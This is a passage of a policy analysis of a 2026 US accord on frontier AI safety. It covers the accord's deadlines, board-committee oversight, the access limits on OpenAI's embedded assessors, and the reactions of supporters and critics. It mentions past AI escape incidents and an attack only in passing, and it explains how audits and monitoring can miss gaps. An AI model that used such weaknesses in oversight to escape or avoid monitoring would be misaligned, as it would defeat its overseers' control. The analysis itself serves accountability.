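The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. On October 4 Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by four officials, including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force had adopted its charter by mid-October. On December 3 its members met representatives of the six companies and set the first deadlines, according to CNA (2026).

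| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do | What they could still lack |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Any findings from the team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | A finished audit |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | Working controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls | Controls that meet the standards |
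| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance with the accord | A committee that has seen a test result |

The order of these deadlines could weaken the first committee meeting. The auditor's deadline is a month before the standards deadline, so an auditor who starts on time may at first have no agreed standards to apply. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no date for completing an audit. The directors might therefore have to judge the company's compliance from management's account alone.

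The meeting's purpose is also narrow. A committee could confirm that the company has an internal team, an auditor and a set of standards, then adjourn without discussing any model. The White House's wording is weakest here too, since each company only "will aim to" hold the meeting. January 31 is 124 days after the signing, enough time for a company to release another major model.

The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. If that period began with Trump's announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027, one day after the deadline for the committee meetings, so it is unlikely to draw much on what the committees learn.

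CNA's account of the December announcement doesn't name a committee at any of the six companies. OpenAI and Anthropic already have board committees for safety, and Alphabet and Meta have committees that deal with risk more broadly. Any of these companies could meet the January deadline by adding the accord to an existing committee's agenda. That would be quick and sensible, but it would improve oversight only if the committee also began to receive the reports the accord describes.

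### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside auditors can tell a board committee only about what the company has let them see. The dispute over OpenAI's embedded assessors shows how restrictive the terms of their access can be.

In September, after details of the Hugging Face attack became public, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Boise State Public Radio reports that the program OpenAI announced in November gives the assessors access to some internal models, training processes and employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, described this as "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

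The critics are more concerned about access to people. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations taking part, explained that OpenAI approves in advance which employees the assessors may talk to. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who contacts them. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can request company statements about things they have learned informally.

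Three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired said they worried that the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back". Korbak is in a dispute with OpenAI, but the terms that Apollo described support his point, because few employees need their company's permission to talk to a colleague.

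OpenAI has reasons to set some limits. A leak could do more damage if outsiders can read more, and the company points out that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment. But the limits also affect what its directors can find out.

Suppose the invented company adopts Apollo's terms. Its safety researcher knows that two repairs to the misuse monitoring are overdue, but she isn't on the approved list. If she writes to an assessor, the assessor has to involve the company before discussing it with her, so she keeps quiet. The assessor tests the model and reports no faults in it. This independent report seems to confirm management's view, and the committee's members feel more confident, although the assessor never examined the monitoring.

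The directors could protect themselves by asking every outside assessor to list the people, records and systems it requested but didn't get. They should also read the findings before anyone edits them, since OpenAI will redact confidential information before its assessors publish. The accord requires neither precaution. It sets no minimum level of access, so a company could count an assessor working on terms like Apollo's as its outside "auditor or evaluator".

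### Supporters and critics

Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" by the leaders of "every major American lab", in a post quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That is nearly true, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies develop their own models. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also considers the accord a positive step in many ways, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

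The best argument for the accord is that it may make future legislation easier to pass. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Companies that have promised to send safety reports to a board committee will find it hard to tell Congress that such reports are impractical. Legislators would still have to write the requirement, because the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, doesn't mention directors.

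Critics reply that a company can ignore the accord without penalty. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord states no consequences, and that safety advocates distinguish "morally binding", as Trump described it, from enforceable. In New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), an AFP article, the French lawyer Eric Barbry asks who will punish companies that don't comply. He adds that the accord's strongest tool is an audit, which won't prevent incidents like those of 2026. He is too pessimistic about audits, because one that finds an open route to the internet can prevent the next escape if the committee acts on it. But he is right that nothing in the accord forces the committee to act.

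Even the signatories were restrained about the accord. Amodei called it "a start", and Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Musk's description fits the plan for the companies to write the standards together, but not the audits, which outsiders are supposed to carry out.

The companies' record on voluntary promises gives the critics some support. xAI fell short of its promise to share test results when it released Grok 4, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Both companies faced criticism but no penalty. Barbry himself thinks voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside" while calls for regulation are growing, so public pressure may have more effect now than it did then.

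The accord's promise about the board committee would also become enforceable under California's SB 53, without action by Congress, if a large developer copied the promise into its safety framework with a reporting schedule. The accord alone would probably not help shareholders much in a Delaware suit, because it is no more binding than the guidance the SolarWinds plaintiffs relied on.
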